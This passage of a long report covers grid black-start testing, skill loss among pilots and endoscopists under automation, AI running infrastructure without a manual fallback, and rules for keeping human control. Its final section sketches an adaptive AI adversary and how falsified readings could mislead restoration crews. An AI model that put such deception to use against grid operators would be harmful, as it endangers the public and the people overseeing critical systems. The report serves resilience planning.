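Such models depend on how likely the restart units are to fail together. If a region has two units that each have a 90% chance of starting, and their failures are independent, the chance that neither starts is 1%. But severe weather can stop several at once. In 2018, FERC concluded that the American grid had enough black-start capability, Utility Dive reported. Less than three years later, most of the Texas units had problems during a single freeze.

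GridEx, NERC's largest exercise, can test how companies share information and make decisions in a crisis, but not how they would restart a dead grid, a process called a black start. Every two years, utilities across North America respond to simulated attacks in the exercise. In planning documents for past exercises, NERC said that including a black start would keep some participants from taking a full part, and that it tested black starts separately, according to E&E News' *DOE to vet grid's ability to reboot after a cyberattack*.

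| Part of recovery | How operators test it | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a black-start unit | Physically, at least every three years in North America | Faults in the switching that follows |
| Energising lines and adding customers | Mostly by simulation, with some field trials | Surges, unexpected demand and wrong relay settings |
| Switching substations by hand | Physically but piecemeal, in routine work and local outages | Shortages of crews, telephones and battery power across a whole region |
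| Restoring power during an attack | Physically, on the Plum Island test grid | The size and electrical behaviour of a real grid |
| Coordinating many companies | In simulators and discussion exercises | Failed telephones and exhausted staff |

The individual steps are therefore much better tested than the connections between them, which have caused trouble in real blackouts. At the Quarantine power station, the failure was between two generators, and in Iberia voice links failed between grid operators, distributors and power stations. Utilities could test more of these connections without shutting down a grid. A control room could turn off its SCADA screens in a simulator while crews drive to real substations and report readings by satellite phone. The utility would learn how long the journeys take and whether the calls get through, and the crews would not need to open any breakers.

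It would have to repeat the drill, just as the European panel recommended repeating joint exercises after the Iberian blackout. Most of the utility workers who trained under RADICS no longer take part in exercises on the island, and Lynn worries that their skills will go stale.

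## Skill loss measured in pilots and endoscopists

The utility workers who trained on Plum Island may forget what they learned because they seldom use it. People who work every day can also lose skills if automation takes over the tasks that kept them in practice. Researchers call this deskilling, and have looked for it in airline pilots and in doctors who examine the bowel for early signs of cancer.

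Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why deskilling matters most in an emergency. Writing mainly about industrial process plants, she argued that designers automate what they can and leave the operator the tasks they cannot think how to automate. Automation also removes the easier daily work that kept the operator in practice. When the operator has to take over, something has usually gone wrong, so the job requires more skill than usual from someone with less practice.

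Part of that skill is a feel for the controls. An experienced process operator moves a plant to a new setting smoothly, with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Bainbridge argued that an expert who has only been watching the automation may perform like a beginner again. Suppose an operator is holding a small island's frequency by hand when the hydro unit from the earlier example picks up 5 MW of demand, and the frequency settles at 49.875 Hz. Raising the unit's output setting by 5 MW would restore 50 Hz. An operator who has lost the feel for the machine might raise it by 10 MW, push the frequency up to 50.125 Hz and have to correct again before anyone can connect the next block of customers.

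Operators also need knowledge, which is harder to recall the less they use it, and a current picture of what the plant is doing. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator who has to take over from a failed computer does not get that time.

Watching the automation does little to keep people ready to take over. Even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Managers sometimes make operators keep a log to hold their attention, but they can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

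In her five-page paper, Bainbridge reasoned from earlier experiments and did not follow any group of operators before and after automation. To test her argument, researchers have to take the automation away from people who are used to it.

### Airline pilots without their automation

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator at a NASA research centre in California. The pilots had flown almost 18,000 hours on average. Each flew with a second pilot, working with the researchers, who carried out routine tasks on request but did not give advice or point out problems.

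The first test measured hand-flying. The pilots flew with the autopilot, then without it, and finally without the flight director as well, a display that shows pilots how to steer. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised with both switched off, yet the group mostly flew well. While approaching the airport area with neither aid, they strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed in 7 of 48 cases, compared with 4 of 48 on autopilot, a difference that could easily be chance. They had more trouble abandoning a landing and climbing away. In one of the two hand-flown conditions, they missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds.

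The pilots did worse when they had to navigate by radio beacon, without the flight management computer that normally follows a route the crew programs before departure. All 16 had learned to do this in training, but none still practised it. Fifteen could tune the equipment and reach the beacon, so they had not forgotten how it worked. The pilots struggled to keep track of where they were and what came next. Seven misjudged the point at which they had to abandon the landing, and six then flew the wrong heading. Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error.

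For the last test, the researchers secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures and fed the pilots false readings. Almost every pilot said aloud that something was wrong, but fewer worked out what it was. When one altimeter lagged, five pilots never checked the other altimeters, and 12 flew more than 300 feet off their assigned altitude. When a blocked sensor made every airspeed reading wrong, 15 of the 16 slowed down until the stall warning went off, and half of them set it off four times or more.

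This pattern is a warning for anyone who relies on people to take over, but it does not prove that automation caused the errors. The study had no comparison group, and these pilots had not taken the same tests earlier in their careers. Pilots who had never used a flight management computer might also have lost their place at an unfamiliar airport.

Some indirect evidence suggests that automation contributed. About every two minutes, the researchers asked the pilots what they were thinking about. The pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time when the computer was navigating and 5% of the time when it was not. Those whose minds wandered most also made the most navigation errors, and mind-wandering accounted for about 30% of the variation in errors between pilots. Casner and colleagues suggest that some pilots had stopped following the flight when the computer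 was navigating and had lost the habit of doing so. But some pilots may be less attentive than others whether or not a computer is navigating.

Casner and colleagues describe an older experiment, reported in 1971, in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them from flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots could still handle the aircraft well, but they had become much worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of their position and recognising faults. The same skills proved fragile in both studies, though the 1971 pilots had stopped flying altogether and the later ones were flying every week or so with automation.

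### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The best-known evidence about AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Researchers judge doctors partly by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI system at the end of 2021. The system marks suspicious growths on the doctor's screen. The clinics used it on some days and not others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years' experience on average.

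Their adenoma detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) was statistically significant, and it remained so after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

Doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per examination after the introduction of AI as before, and they found cancer in eight patients afterwards, compared with six before. These numbers are too small to rule out harm, but they suggest that the doctors were mainly missing less dangerous growths.

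The study was observational. Clinics assigned AI to patients by date, but nobody could randomly assign patients to the periods before and after its introduction, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, told the Science Media Centre (2025) that the extra work might explain the fall. However, the study counted only diagnostic examinations. If the doctors had been doing screening examinations before the suspension, their total workload may have risen much less than the diagnostic count. The waiting-list patients may also have differed from earlier ones in ways the adjustment missed.

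Chance could also have exaggerated the fall, which was largest at the two clinics with the highest initial detection rates. A clinic that has an unusually good three months will tend to do worse in the next three, whether or not it starts using AI.

Budzyń and colleagues argue that such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much over a few months for unrelated reasons. But the doctors' experience also makes it hard to believe that they lost a skill so quickly. A change in attention is easier to believe, and Budzyń and colleagues favour this explanation themselves. They suggest that doctors who get used to help may concentrate less when they have to work alone, and cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less while using AI to look for polyps.

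The result also raised doubts about earlier trials of the technology. Doctors in the Polish clinics found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI, compared with 22.4% without it in the same months and 28.4% before its introduction. A trial whose doctors switch between working with and without AI could therefore overstate its benefit, because their detection rate without it may already have fallen.

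American data suggest the benefit is real in at least some places. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and colleagues, 2026) compared veterans' hospitals that received AI devices with others that did not, so the doctors in the comparison group were not switching between working with and without AI. The detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at hospitals with the devices and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others, according to *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026). These figures do not measure how well the doctors would do if the devices failed.

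### Later studies that found no decline

Two other research teams have looked for the same loss and not found it. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed doctors for three years at a Yokohama hospital where half the examination rooms had AI. In the rooms without it, detection did not decline, and the doctors who had been good at finding adenomas before AI arrived seemed to get better. In February 2026 the same team wrote in *Reply to Henry and East* that studies of deskilling differed too much in their methods, periods and patients to settle the question.

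The most direct test is a Norwegian trial reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). It covered 5,013 examinations by 13 doctors who worked without AI, then with it, then without it again.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
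| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Polish figures are for adenomas, while the Norwegian ones are for all polyps of at least 5 mm. AI helped the less experienced doctors while they were using it. Their rate afterwards, 36.3%, was higher than at the start mainly because the doctors who usually found more polyps did a larger share of the examinations then. The increase almost disappeared when the researchers accounted for differences between doctors. The experienced doctors' rate hardly changed.

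The Norwegian result makes a large, lasting loss of skill less likely, but it does not rule out a smaller one. A fall from 28.3% to about 23% would be within its margin of error for the experienced doctors. The trial also would not have detected any decline in spotting polyps smaller than 5 mm, which are easy to overlook.

Both results could be correct. The Polish doctors alternated between days with AI and days without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors stopped using it and then did up to several hundred examinations alone. If AI mainly makes people less attentive, they may recover after a few weeks of working without it. That recovery would help patients but do little for a grid operator, who has to perform well in the first hours after the automation fails.

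None of these studies covers more than a few years, and longer disuse may do more harm. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated system for over a decade. When they lost the system, they no longer knew how to do several routine tasks.

### From cockpits and clinics to control rooms

None of these researchers tested grid operators, so applying their results to a control room is an argument by analogy. The nearest evidence in Bainbridge's paper compares experienced and inexperienced process operators, but it did not follow them as their plants became automated. The evidence that practice helped the Ukrainian crews in 2015 came from interviews, not measurements of skill.

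Black starts are too rare for operators to learn full grid restoration on the job, so they have always had to learn it from drills. The simplest version of the deskilling argument, that automation takes away regular practice, therefore does not fit grid restoration.

Automation can take away operators' regular experience of how the network behaves and how to diagnose faults, which drills build on. Suppose three neighbouring substations lose power. Software may show at once which section of line has failed. An operator working from telephone calls has to remember that one line feeds all three, and that a fourth substation nearer the source is on the same line. If the fourth still has power, the fault must lie beyond it. An operator who has read the answer off a screen for ten years may take longer to think of the fourth substation than one who traces faults every week.

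The pilots in the simulator had the most trouble with this kind of thinking. "You have to build that picture, rely on it, and update it," Casner told Inside Science. Restoring a grid without SCADA requires similar thinking, which is why some control rooms plan to use paper diagrams and coloured pins. Throwing a switch at a substation is more like hand-flying. If the comparison holds, a utility should worry more about control room staff losing track of the network than about crews forgetting how to close a breaker.

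Grid operators have some advantages over pilots. They work in teams and follow written restoration plans, and during a restart they usually have minutes to think about a step, while a pilot close to a stall has seconds. They also regularly have to solve problems caused by storms and equipment faults. Bainbridge noted that frequent alarms provide practice, so the most reliable automated systems may require the most spending on training. This would apply to a utility whose software handles nearly every fault.

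Practice cannot help much when a failure leaves people too little time to act, as in the last 80 seconds before the Iberian blackout. For failures that develop within seconds, Bainbridge advised relying on automatic protection, and not building the plant if such protection was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

Researchers could test grid operators directly by giving them the same simulated faults with and without their usual software, and repeating the test every year as their utility automates more of its work. Including a utility that is not adding automation would avoid the main weakness of the pilot study.

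### How often people need to practise

Employers can respond to skill loss by scheduling practice, as airlines already do. Rosenbluth points out in *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?* that pilots receive special training to keep their skills sharp now that planes have autopilot.

How often people need practice depends on the skill. Under the rules in force when Casner and colleagues wrote, a pilot could go almost two years without flying and still be allowed to fly alone in good visibility, but lost the right to fly on instruments, which takes more thought, after six months. Casner and colleagues also cite a 2011 paper in the *British Journal of Anaesthesia* that found people still had a complex procedural skill a year after one realistic simulator session, which suggests that the effects of good training can last longer.

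North American control room operators must have restoration training every year. If a blackout is equally likely on any day, the chance that it comes more than four months after an operator's last annual session is 8 ÷ 12, or 67%. With a session every six months, the chance falls to 2 ÷ 6, or 33%. These figures are a rough guide, because skills fade gradually and four months is just the interval that the 1971 experiment happened to test. They suggest that annual training is somewhat too infrequent for the skills that fade fastest.

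More frequent practice need not take much time or money. An operator who works 200 shifts a year and spends two of them on drills gives up 1% of working time, and one drill shift a month would take 6%. Bainbridge thought that a very basic simulator could teach how a process behaves, and that only fast, accurate reactions required a realistic one. Casner and colleagues also thought that ordinary computer-based simulators might be enough to maintain thinking skills, which fade fastest and would then be the cheapest to practise.

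What people practise matters too. Seven of the 16 pilots said their airline's regular training at least sometimes covered puzzling instrument readings, but they handled the false readings no better than the rest. With so few pilots, the study could have missed a modest benefit. Casner and colleagues suspect that the training covered only a few familiar failures, so the pilots had learned to recognise those but not to diagnose new ones.

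Bainbridge recommended using simulators to present faults that the trainer knows about and the trainee does not. A control room could do the same by changing the fault in every drill and sometimes giving operators a false reading. She also suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in every shift. In a grid control room, operators could spend half an hour predicting the effect of a particular line failing and comparing their answer with the computer's. This would be safe on a live grid because it requires no switching.

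Doctors have less guidance than pilots on preventing skill loss. Yuichi Mori of the University of Oslo, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Lenharo that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now".

Refresher training also assumes that people once learned the skill properly. All the pilots had learned to fly by hand before they depended on automation, and Casner and colleagues warned that their reassuring result on hand-flying might not hold if airlines cut back that early training. Bainbridge had the same concern about plants, where operators who had once run them manually would be succeeded by people without that experience.

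A small experiment suggests that AI could make it harder to learn a skill for the first time. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave 52 software engineers a basic coding task and let half of them use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the engineers who had used the assistant scored 50% on average and the others 67%, Lenharo reports. The assistant users did especially badly on questions about finding errors. The experiment covered one short task, so it can't show what years of such work would do. But a utility that hires people straight into a highly automated control room may have to teach them to run the grid without its software from scratch, because they would have no manual skills to refresh.

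## Running infrastructure with AI and no manual alternative

Under AI-only operation, AI would make and carry out the control decisions, and the company would have no staffed, tested way for people to run the system instead. Very little infrastructure runs this way today, but companies could get there gradually through savings that each look sensible. Nobody could then take over if the automation failed, whereas an operator who is merely out of practice still can, even if slowly and with mistakes.

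### What AI does in control rooms now

AI mostly advises operators in the control rooms of large power grids. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the organisation that runs most of the Texas grid, describes machine-learning systems that give operators real-time recommendations so they can decide faster. The US Department of Energy is funding AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators, according to Larson's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (2026). In The Tribune's *AI can improve forecasting, decision-making and grid reliability in power sector*, the head of India's Central Electricity Authority also spoke of decision support for tasks such as forecasting demand. An Indian minister said human oversight must remain central to critical grid operations, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt looking at AI to improve grid management,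 enable predictive maintenance*.

In North America, NERC requires grid operators to staff their real-time desks with people it has certified. But its cybersecurity standards contain nothing for or against AI, because NERC drafted almost all of them before generative AI became common, as Energy Central points out.

Relays and governors already act without anyone's approval, but they follow fixed rules that engineers can test in advance. Machine learning has a smaller role at this level. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written with eight other agencies, lists established and potential uses. Some modern controllers run small pre-trained models that detect abnormal readings or keep equipment in a known safe state. Other models search SCADA data for early signs of failing equipment and alert operators. Companies typically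 use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, in their business networks.

In 2022 the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR let a machine-learning system control part of a chemical plant for 35 days, though separate safety equipment could still shut the plant down. Dragos' *Preparing Critical Infrastructure for the AI Revolution* (2026) describes serious discussions and some early deployments of AI agents that make decisions at battery, solar and wind farms and in mining. Robert Lee, Dragos' chief executive, gives no figures. Dragos sells monitoring for industrial networks, which gives it a commercial interest in the risk but also lets it see what its customers are installing.

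Finland seems more cautious. ETN's *Tekoäly ei saa vielä päättää teollisuusverkoissa* quotes a manager at the IT company Advania who knew of no industrial network in the country where AI made changes without human approval.

AI-only operation is therefore mostly a future possibility. None of these sources describes a regional or national grid without human operators, and the cases where AI does operate alone are limited to individual sites or parts of sites. But public accounts may lag behind practice, because companies have reasons to keep their newest control systems private.

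In *Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools*, Svensson, Borell and Osvalder (2026) surveyed 15 Nordic grid operators. The operators regarded automation as essential because more volatile generation requires more active balancing, but they worried about reliability, stress and the skills they would need. Some of their hesitation came from experience with too many tools and outdated systems.

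### What people need in order to take over

A company has a manual alternative to AI only if it has enough people to run the system, equipment they can operate by hand, a way for them to see the system's state without the AI, and a process slow enough for them to control.

In March 2019, ransomware (malicious software that locks files until the victim pays) spread through the computers of Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer. The company cut its plants off from the network and switched many of them to manual procedures. It kept producing, although the division that shapes aluminium into parts lost much of its output at first. Manual operation required people who knew how to run each plant. A company that had replaced most of those people with AI would have had to find them first, and some might have retired years earlier.

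Staff numbers matter most when a fault reaches many machines at once. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers could not restart normally until someone removed the bad file by hand. If every computer had taken 15 minutes to fix, repairs would have taken about 2.1 million hours, or a 40-hour week for about 53,000 people. That figure is only illustrative, because some computers recovered after several restarts. The fault did not involve AI, but a supplier could send a faulty AI model to thousands of controllers in the same way.

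Staff also need controls they can work by hand. Ukrainian crews could close breakers at the substations in 2015 because their companies had kept the old manual controls. Battery inverters, by contrast, take their settings electronically. If a site had 50 inverters and a technician with a laptop needed 20 minutes to reset each one, resetting them all would take one technician almost 17 hours. CISA warns that some industrial devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work. It advises buyers to ask whether a device can run on site without an internet connection, and to make sure they can switch the AI off.

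Operators who take over have to know what the system is doing. Suppose AI normally reduces 400 alarms to the five that matter. If it fails during a storm, the operators face all 400. If it keeps running but misreads a sensor, they may see five plausible alarms and miss the real problem. A backup screen doesn't help if it gets its information from the same AI.

CISA recommends training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as voltage readings, vibration sensors or their own senses. *AI Has to be Reliable Before We Trust it with our Grid* (Knuckey, 2026) cites an engineer who said that some veteran workers can tell whether a substation is working just by listening to it. Workers who have only seen the substation on a screen would not have learned to do that.

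### When the process becomes too fast for people

Using AI to operate closer to the limits of its equipment can leave a company unable to run the system manually, even if it keeps its staff, hand controls and instruments.

Suppose two identical power lines supply a city. Each can carry 1,000 MW indefinitely, or 1,300 MW for two minutes before a relay disconnects it. If one line fails, the other has to carry everything. Human operators need ten minutes to start other power stations and reduce the flow, so they must keep the combined flow at or below 1,000 MW. An AI system that controls batteries in the city could reduce the flow in 30 seconds, so the power company lets the lines carry a combined 1,300 MW.

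If the AI stops working at that level, customers notice nothing at first. But if a line then fails, the operators have two minutes to do a job that takes ten. To be safe, they have to cut the flow by 300 MW as soon as they lose the AI. That may be easy on a mild night, but on the coldest evening of the year the city may have no spare generation, and the operators would have to disconnect customers.

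According to Knuckey, one benefit of AI is that the same lines can carry more power, which gives companies a reason to use up the lines' safety margin. They can also keep some of it, as South Australia's grid operator did when it limited power imports after the 2016 blackout.

| What is missing | How a company could find out | How it could recover the ability |
|---|---|---|
| Trained people | Count the staff needed to cover a full day without AI | Hire and train, which may take years |
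| Hand-operable equipment | Disconnect a device from its network and try to operate it | Add local controls or replace the device |
| An independent view | Turn off the AI and see which readings remain | Install separate sensors and show operators the raw data |
| Enough time | Compare normal operating levels with the limits that people could manage | Operate further from the limits, at higher cost |

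### The case for relying on AI

People have never been able to run every part of a grid by hand, and requiring that a person be able to do a protection relay's job would make the grid less safe. On 28 April 2025, Spain's operators could not connect reactors fast enough to stop the voltage rising, and more grid control may soon have to happen faster than operators can act. *NERC Reliability Guideline Signals Expanded Focus on Reliability Effects* (2026), an article by the law firm Morgan Lewis, reports that NERC has seen large new electricity users reduce their demand, or make it swing rapidly, within seconds, which leaves operators little or no time to respond.

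AI could also preserve skills that utilities are losing as experienced staff retire. Knuckey describes efforts to record what these staff know before they leave, including handwritten notes from substations as much as 70 years old. A new operator could then ask the AI about equipment that no current employee has ever repaired. During an AI outage, the records would help only if the utility also keeps them in a form that people can read without the AI.

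Faster recovery from ordinary faults might be worth an occasional long outage. Suppose a utility has ten serious outages in ten years and takes 6 hours to recover from each, or 60 hours in total. With AI, it recovers from nine of them in 2 hours each, or 18 hours, but in the tenth the AI fails. If the utility has no manual alternative, customers are better off overall as long as that outage lasts less than 42 hours. If it has kept its manual alternative and recovers in 6 hours, the total is 24 hours.

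In this example, giving up the manual alternative saves money but makes outages longer. A utility would have to compare the cost of keeping people practiced in manual operation with the harm from one very long outage. The comparison also depends on treating all hours as equal, but forty hours without power in one stretch can do far more damage than ten four-hour outages, because backup batteries and fuel run out.

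Manual control is too slow for the first seconds of a failure, but the fallback for fast automation can be simpler automation. *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), a briefing by suppliers of industrial control systems and other specialists, describes a precedent from the 1990s, when engineers working on nuclear plants found that the software in proposed digital replacements for analogue circuits was too large to verify completely. For some systems where a failure would be extremely serious, they enclosed the digital device in a simpler one with fixed logic that they could test fully.

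A grid operator could likewise let an AI decide how much power a battery supplies, while a simple controller keeps the voltage within limits and holds the battery at a safe setting if the AI fails. This would give people time to decide what to do next. The operator would still need trained staff for the hours that follow, when they may have to choose which customers to reconnect or agree on a restart plan with other companies.

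### AI in restoration so far

The evidence that AI can speed up restoration comes mainly from simulations and demonstrations. Researchers have trained systems to choose switching sequences on simulated networks, where mistakes do no harm and the software can make thousands of attempts. A real blackout may involve damaged lines, wrong readings and customer demand that differs from the simulation.

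Knuckey saw a demonstration of a substation's digital twin, a detailed computer model that the technology company GlobalLogic was still developing. An operator told the AI to open a disconnector, a switch that isolates equipment and is not meant to interrupt a heavy current. The system did not open it because a breaker had to open first. Ordinary interlocks already enforce such rules, but this system had derived the rule from the utility's written procedures, so no engineer had to program it.

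A tool like this might have caught the mismatch between the test and restart procedures at South Australia's Quarantine power station, but only if it had compared the two and recognised that the difference mattered. If it had just enforced the restart procedure, it would have approved the switching sequence that failed.

After a storm, AI may be most useful for finding damage. Hitachi Energy is using artificial images of snow-covered power lines to train software that inspects real lines from drones. The company's Carlos Elena-Lenz told Knuckey that such a system should also be able to rank the damage and assign crews. Suppose a utility restoring power spends 4 hours finding faults and 6 hours repairing them. Software that found every fault instantly would still leave its crews with 6 hours of repairs.

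The Redhouse trial in Scotland supports automated restoration in general, because it used live equipment, but it had no real customers.

Another problem is that language models make mistakes. Yuriy Yuzifovich, GlobalLogic's chief technology officer for enterprise AI, told Knuckey that a popular assistant gave him the right source about nine times out of ten when it searched the web. A system built for grid work could do much better. But even if it got each step right 99% of the time and errors were independent, a 20-step switching sequence would contain at least one mistake 18% of the time. Yuzifovich also pointed out that users don't know which answers are wrong. An operator can check every step, which keeps the operator in practice but uses up some of the time the AI saves.

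### Advice and rules on human control

CISA and its partner agencies give the most detailed advice on keeping an alternative to AI. They tell operators to ensure that any process using AI can revert to conventional automation or manual control, and to set performance limits that trigger the switch. Incident plans should explain how to bypass or replace the AI. The agencies also advise companies to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. They write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for industrial systems.

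This advice is voluntary, and a company could follow its wording by reverting to conventional automation, without keeping anyone who can run the process if that automation also fails. The agencies warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose their manual skills, but they do not say how long a company should be able to operate without AI.

*AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* proposes a firmer limit, a "bright line" against letting generative AI control high-consequence systems on its own, because the AI can respond differently to the same input. A human "command broker" would make the final decision. Participants came from suppliers such as Honeywell and Schneider Electric, and from NERC, but the International Society of Automation, which published the briefing, says the briefing is not an official position.

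A rule like this would keep people in charge, but they might still lose the ability to run the system. An operator who has to approve 120 recommendations an hour has 30 seconds for each and may learn little beyond how to approve them. Predictable software can also be wrong. A model that always accepts readings from a frozen sensor will make the same mistake every time, and it would still be permitted under the suppliers' distinction.

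Another idea is to let AI act alone only if it can undo its mistakes. Timo Lindfors, the Advania manager quoted by ETN, wants AI to present a plan for reversing each change before making it. Companies would start with low-risk tasks and relax the limits as the system proved reliable. This suits the data networks he was discussing, where an engineer can restore an old setting, but on a power grid, reclosing a breaker does not restart the generators that shut down when it opened.

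The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI, which includes AI used as a safety component in supplying electricity, gas, heating or water. Developers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, override their decisions and stop them safely. The requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed it for these systems until 2 December 2027.

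The duty does not require a utility to show that it can supply power after someone stops the AI. The Act may also miss the systems a grid depends on most, because its preamble describes safety components as systems that protect infrastructure but are not necessary for it to function. AI that decides which power stations run might not fit that description.

### Proving that people can take over

A stricter rule would require a company to demonstrate its manual alternative before allowing AI to control equipment. The company might switch the AI off for 72 hours and measure how long people take to bring the system under stable control and whether they can keep it there. It could run the test in a simulator first, then on the real system during a quiet period, with the AI ready to resume. After the AI was switched back on, it would only give advice until staff had compared its decisions with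 their own.

Even planning such a test could expose a shortage of staff. Suppose a control room has 20 operators and uses four on each eight-hour shift, but would need ten on each without AI. If nobody works two shifts in a day, the first two shifts would use all 20 operators and leave nobody for the night shift.

Passing one test would not prove that the fallback is reliable. If people would fail to take over in 10% of cases, the company would still have a 90% chance of passing a single test, and it would need 29 independent tests to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. A few tests are therefore better at finding permanent faults, such as missing hand controls, than occasional human error. Taking over on a quiet day would also be easier than during the storm or heatwave in which the AI might fail.

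Seventy-two hours may be too short as well. Reloading a faulty model might take a day, but Dragos asks what would happen if an AI supplier went bankrupt or another company bought it. Finding a replacement could take months. Even operators with a working copy may have to wait, because they need to know why the AI failed before they trust it again. CISA warns that recovery can take longer when people cannot explain an AI system's decisions. The Ukrainian companies attacked in 2015 ran without their automation for almost a year.

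Regulators could base the required period of manual operation on how long it would take to replace the AI. A plant that could return to its old control software within a day might need to show only a few days of manual operation. A grid operator with no other software would need enough staff to run the grid manually for months, or a second system from a different supplier. New York's auditors examined how utilities use AI and cited a risk in "growing dependency", according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*.

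## Whether recovery built for accidents works against an adaptive AI adversary

A company that can run its system by hand after its AI fails might still be unable to do so while someone is attacking it. Most recovery plans assume an accident, such as a storm or a faulty update, but an adaptive adversary watches the recovery and changes its actions in response. The people who attacked Ukraine's grid adapted between attacks, and an AI might do so within minutes.

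### Accidents and adversaries

Suppose a utility has three independent ways to restart its grid, each of which fails 10% of the time. The chance that all three fail by accident is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or one blackout in 1,000. An adversary that can disable two of them leaves the utility relying on the third, so the risk rises to 10%. If all three need the same telephone exchange, an adversary that finds this out may defeat them all by disabling the exchange.

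| Ways to restart | All fail by accident | All fail after an adversary disables two | All fail after an adversary disables something they all need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 10% | 100% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1% | 100% |

Planners may not be able to tell from past accidents how much the exchange matters. If it breaks down in one blackout in 100, the overall risk of failure is about 1.1%, which a planner might accept. But an adversary's chance of disabling the exchange has little to do with how often it breaks down on its own. Real grids have similar weak points. For example, all 28 of the Texas restart units used natural gas as their main fuel.

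*Defending Critical Infrastructure* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2006) criticises planners for treating attacks as if they were random breakdowns. Engineers may call a system robust if no single failure can stop it, or if only very unlikely combinations of failures can. But an attacker chooses a combination for the damage it does, however unlikely it would be as an accident.

In a model of part of the US Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the government's emergency store of crude oil, an attacker could cut output to zero by destroying the two storage sites that supply the pipelines. When planners protected a "backbone" of important components, the attacker had to destroy at least seven others to cut output by more than half.

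### Planning for the worst attack

Grid planners can look for such combinations by calculating what an intelligent attacker would do. Salmeron, Wood and Baldick (2004), in *Analysis of Electric Grid Security Under Terrorist Threat*, identified the most important parts of a grid by working out the most disruptive attack that someone with limited resources could make. Brown and colleagues, who included Salmeron and Wood, added a choice of defences. Their defender-attacker-defender model has three steps:

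min (over w) max (over x) min (over y) cost

First the defender chooses which components to harden (w). The attacker sees this and chooses the attack that does the most harm (x). The operator then runs what is left of the grid (y) to minimize cost, which comes mainly from unmet demand.

In a small example, a town needs 100 MW and has three power lines, which can carry 60, 50 and 40 MW. The utility can harden one line and the attacker can cut two. Without any hardening, the attacker cuts the two largest lines and the town is 60 MW short. If the utility hardens the 60 MW line, the attacker cuts the other two and the shortage is 40 MW. Hardening the 50 MW line leaves a shortage of 50 MW, and hardening the 40 MW line makes no difference, so the utility should harden the 60 MW line.

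The best lines to harden are harder to identify on a larger network. Brown and colleagues used a standard test grid with 69 lines, where the attacker could cut four and the defender could harden eight. With no defences, the worst attack cost $915,023 an hour. The best defence reduced that to $421,028, but it hardened only two of the four lines cut in the original attack.

A planner might instead harden all four of those lines and then choose the other four as well as possible. In the model this cost $538,192 an hour, almost 28% more than the best defence, because the attacker moved to lines the planner had left exposed.

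The model assumes that the attacker knows the grid perfectly. Brown and colleagues consider this prudent because a less informed attacker could not do more damage than a fully informed one. The assumption may also be realistic, because in their exercises teams of military officers using only public sources often found everything they needed to plan a devastating attack.

But the model optimistically treats the operator as knowing exactly what is damaged and responding in the best possible way. In 2015, the Ukrainian control rooms lost both their view of the grid and their remote control of it. If an attacker can deceive the operator, the real damage may exceed the model's worst case.

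For example, suppose a utility has one crew to restore two substations, one serving 30,000 customers and the other 3,000. Each takes four hours. If the crew starts with the larger one, customers go without power for a total of 144,000 hours. If an attacker falsifies a reading so that the larger substation appears to have power, the crew may restore the smaller one first. The total then rises by 75%, to 252,000 hours, even though the attacker has damaged nothing else.

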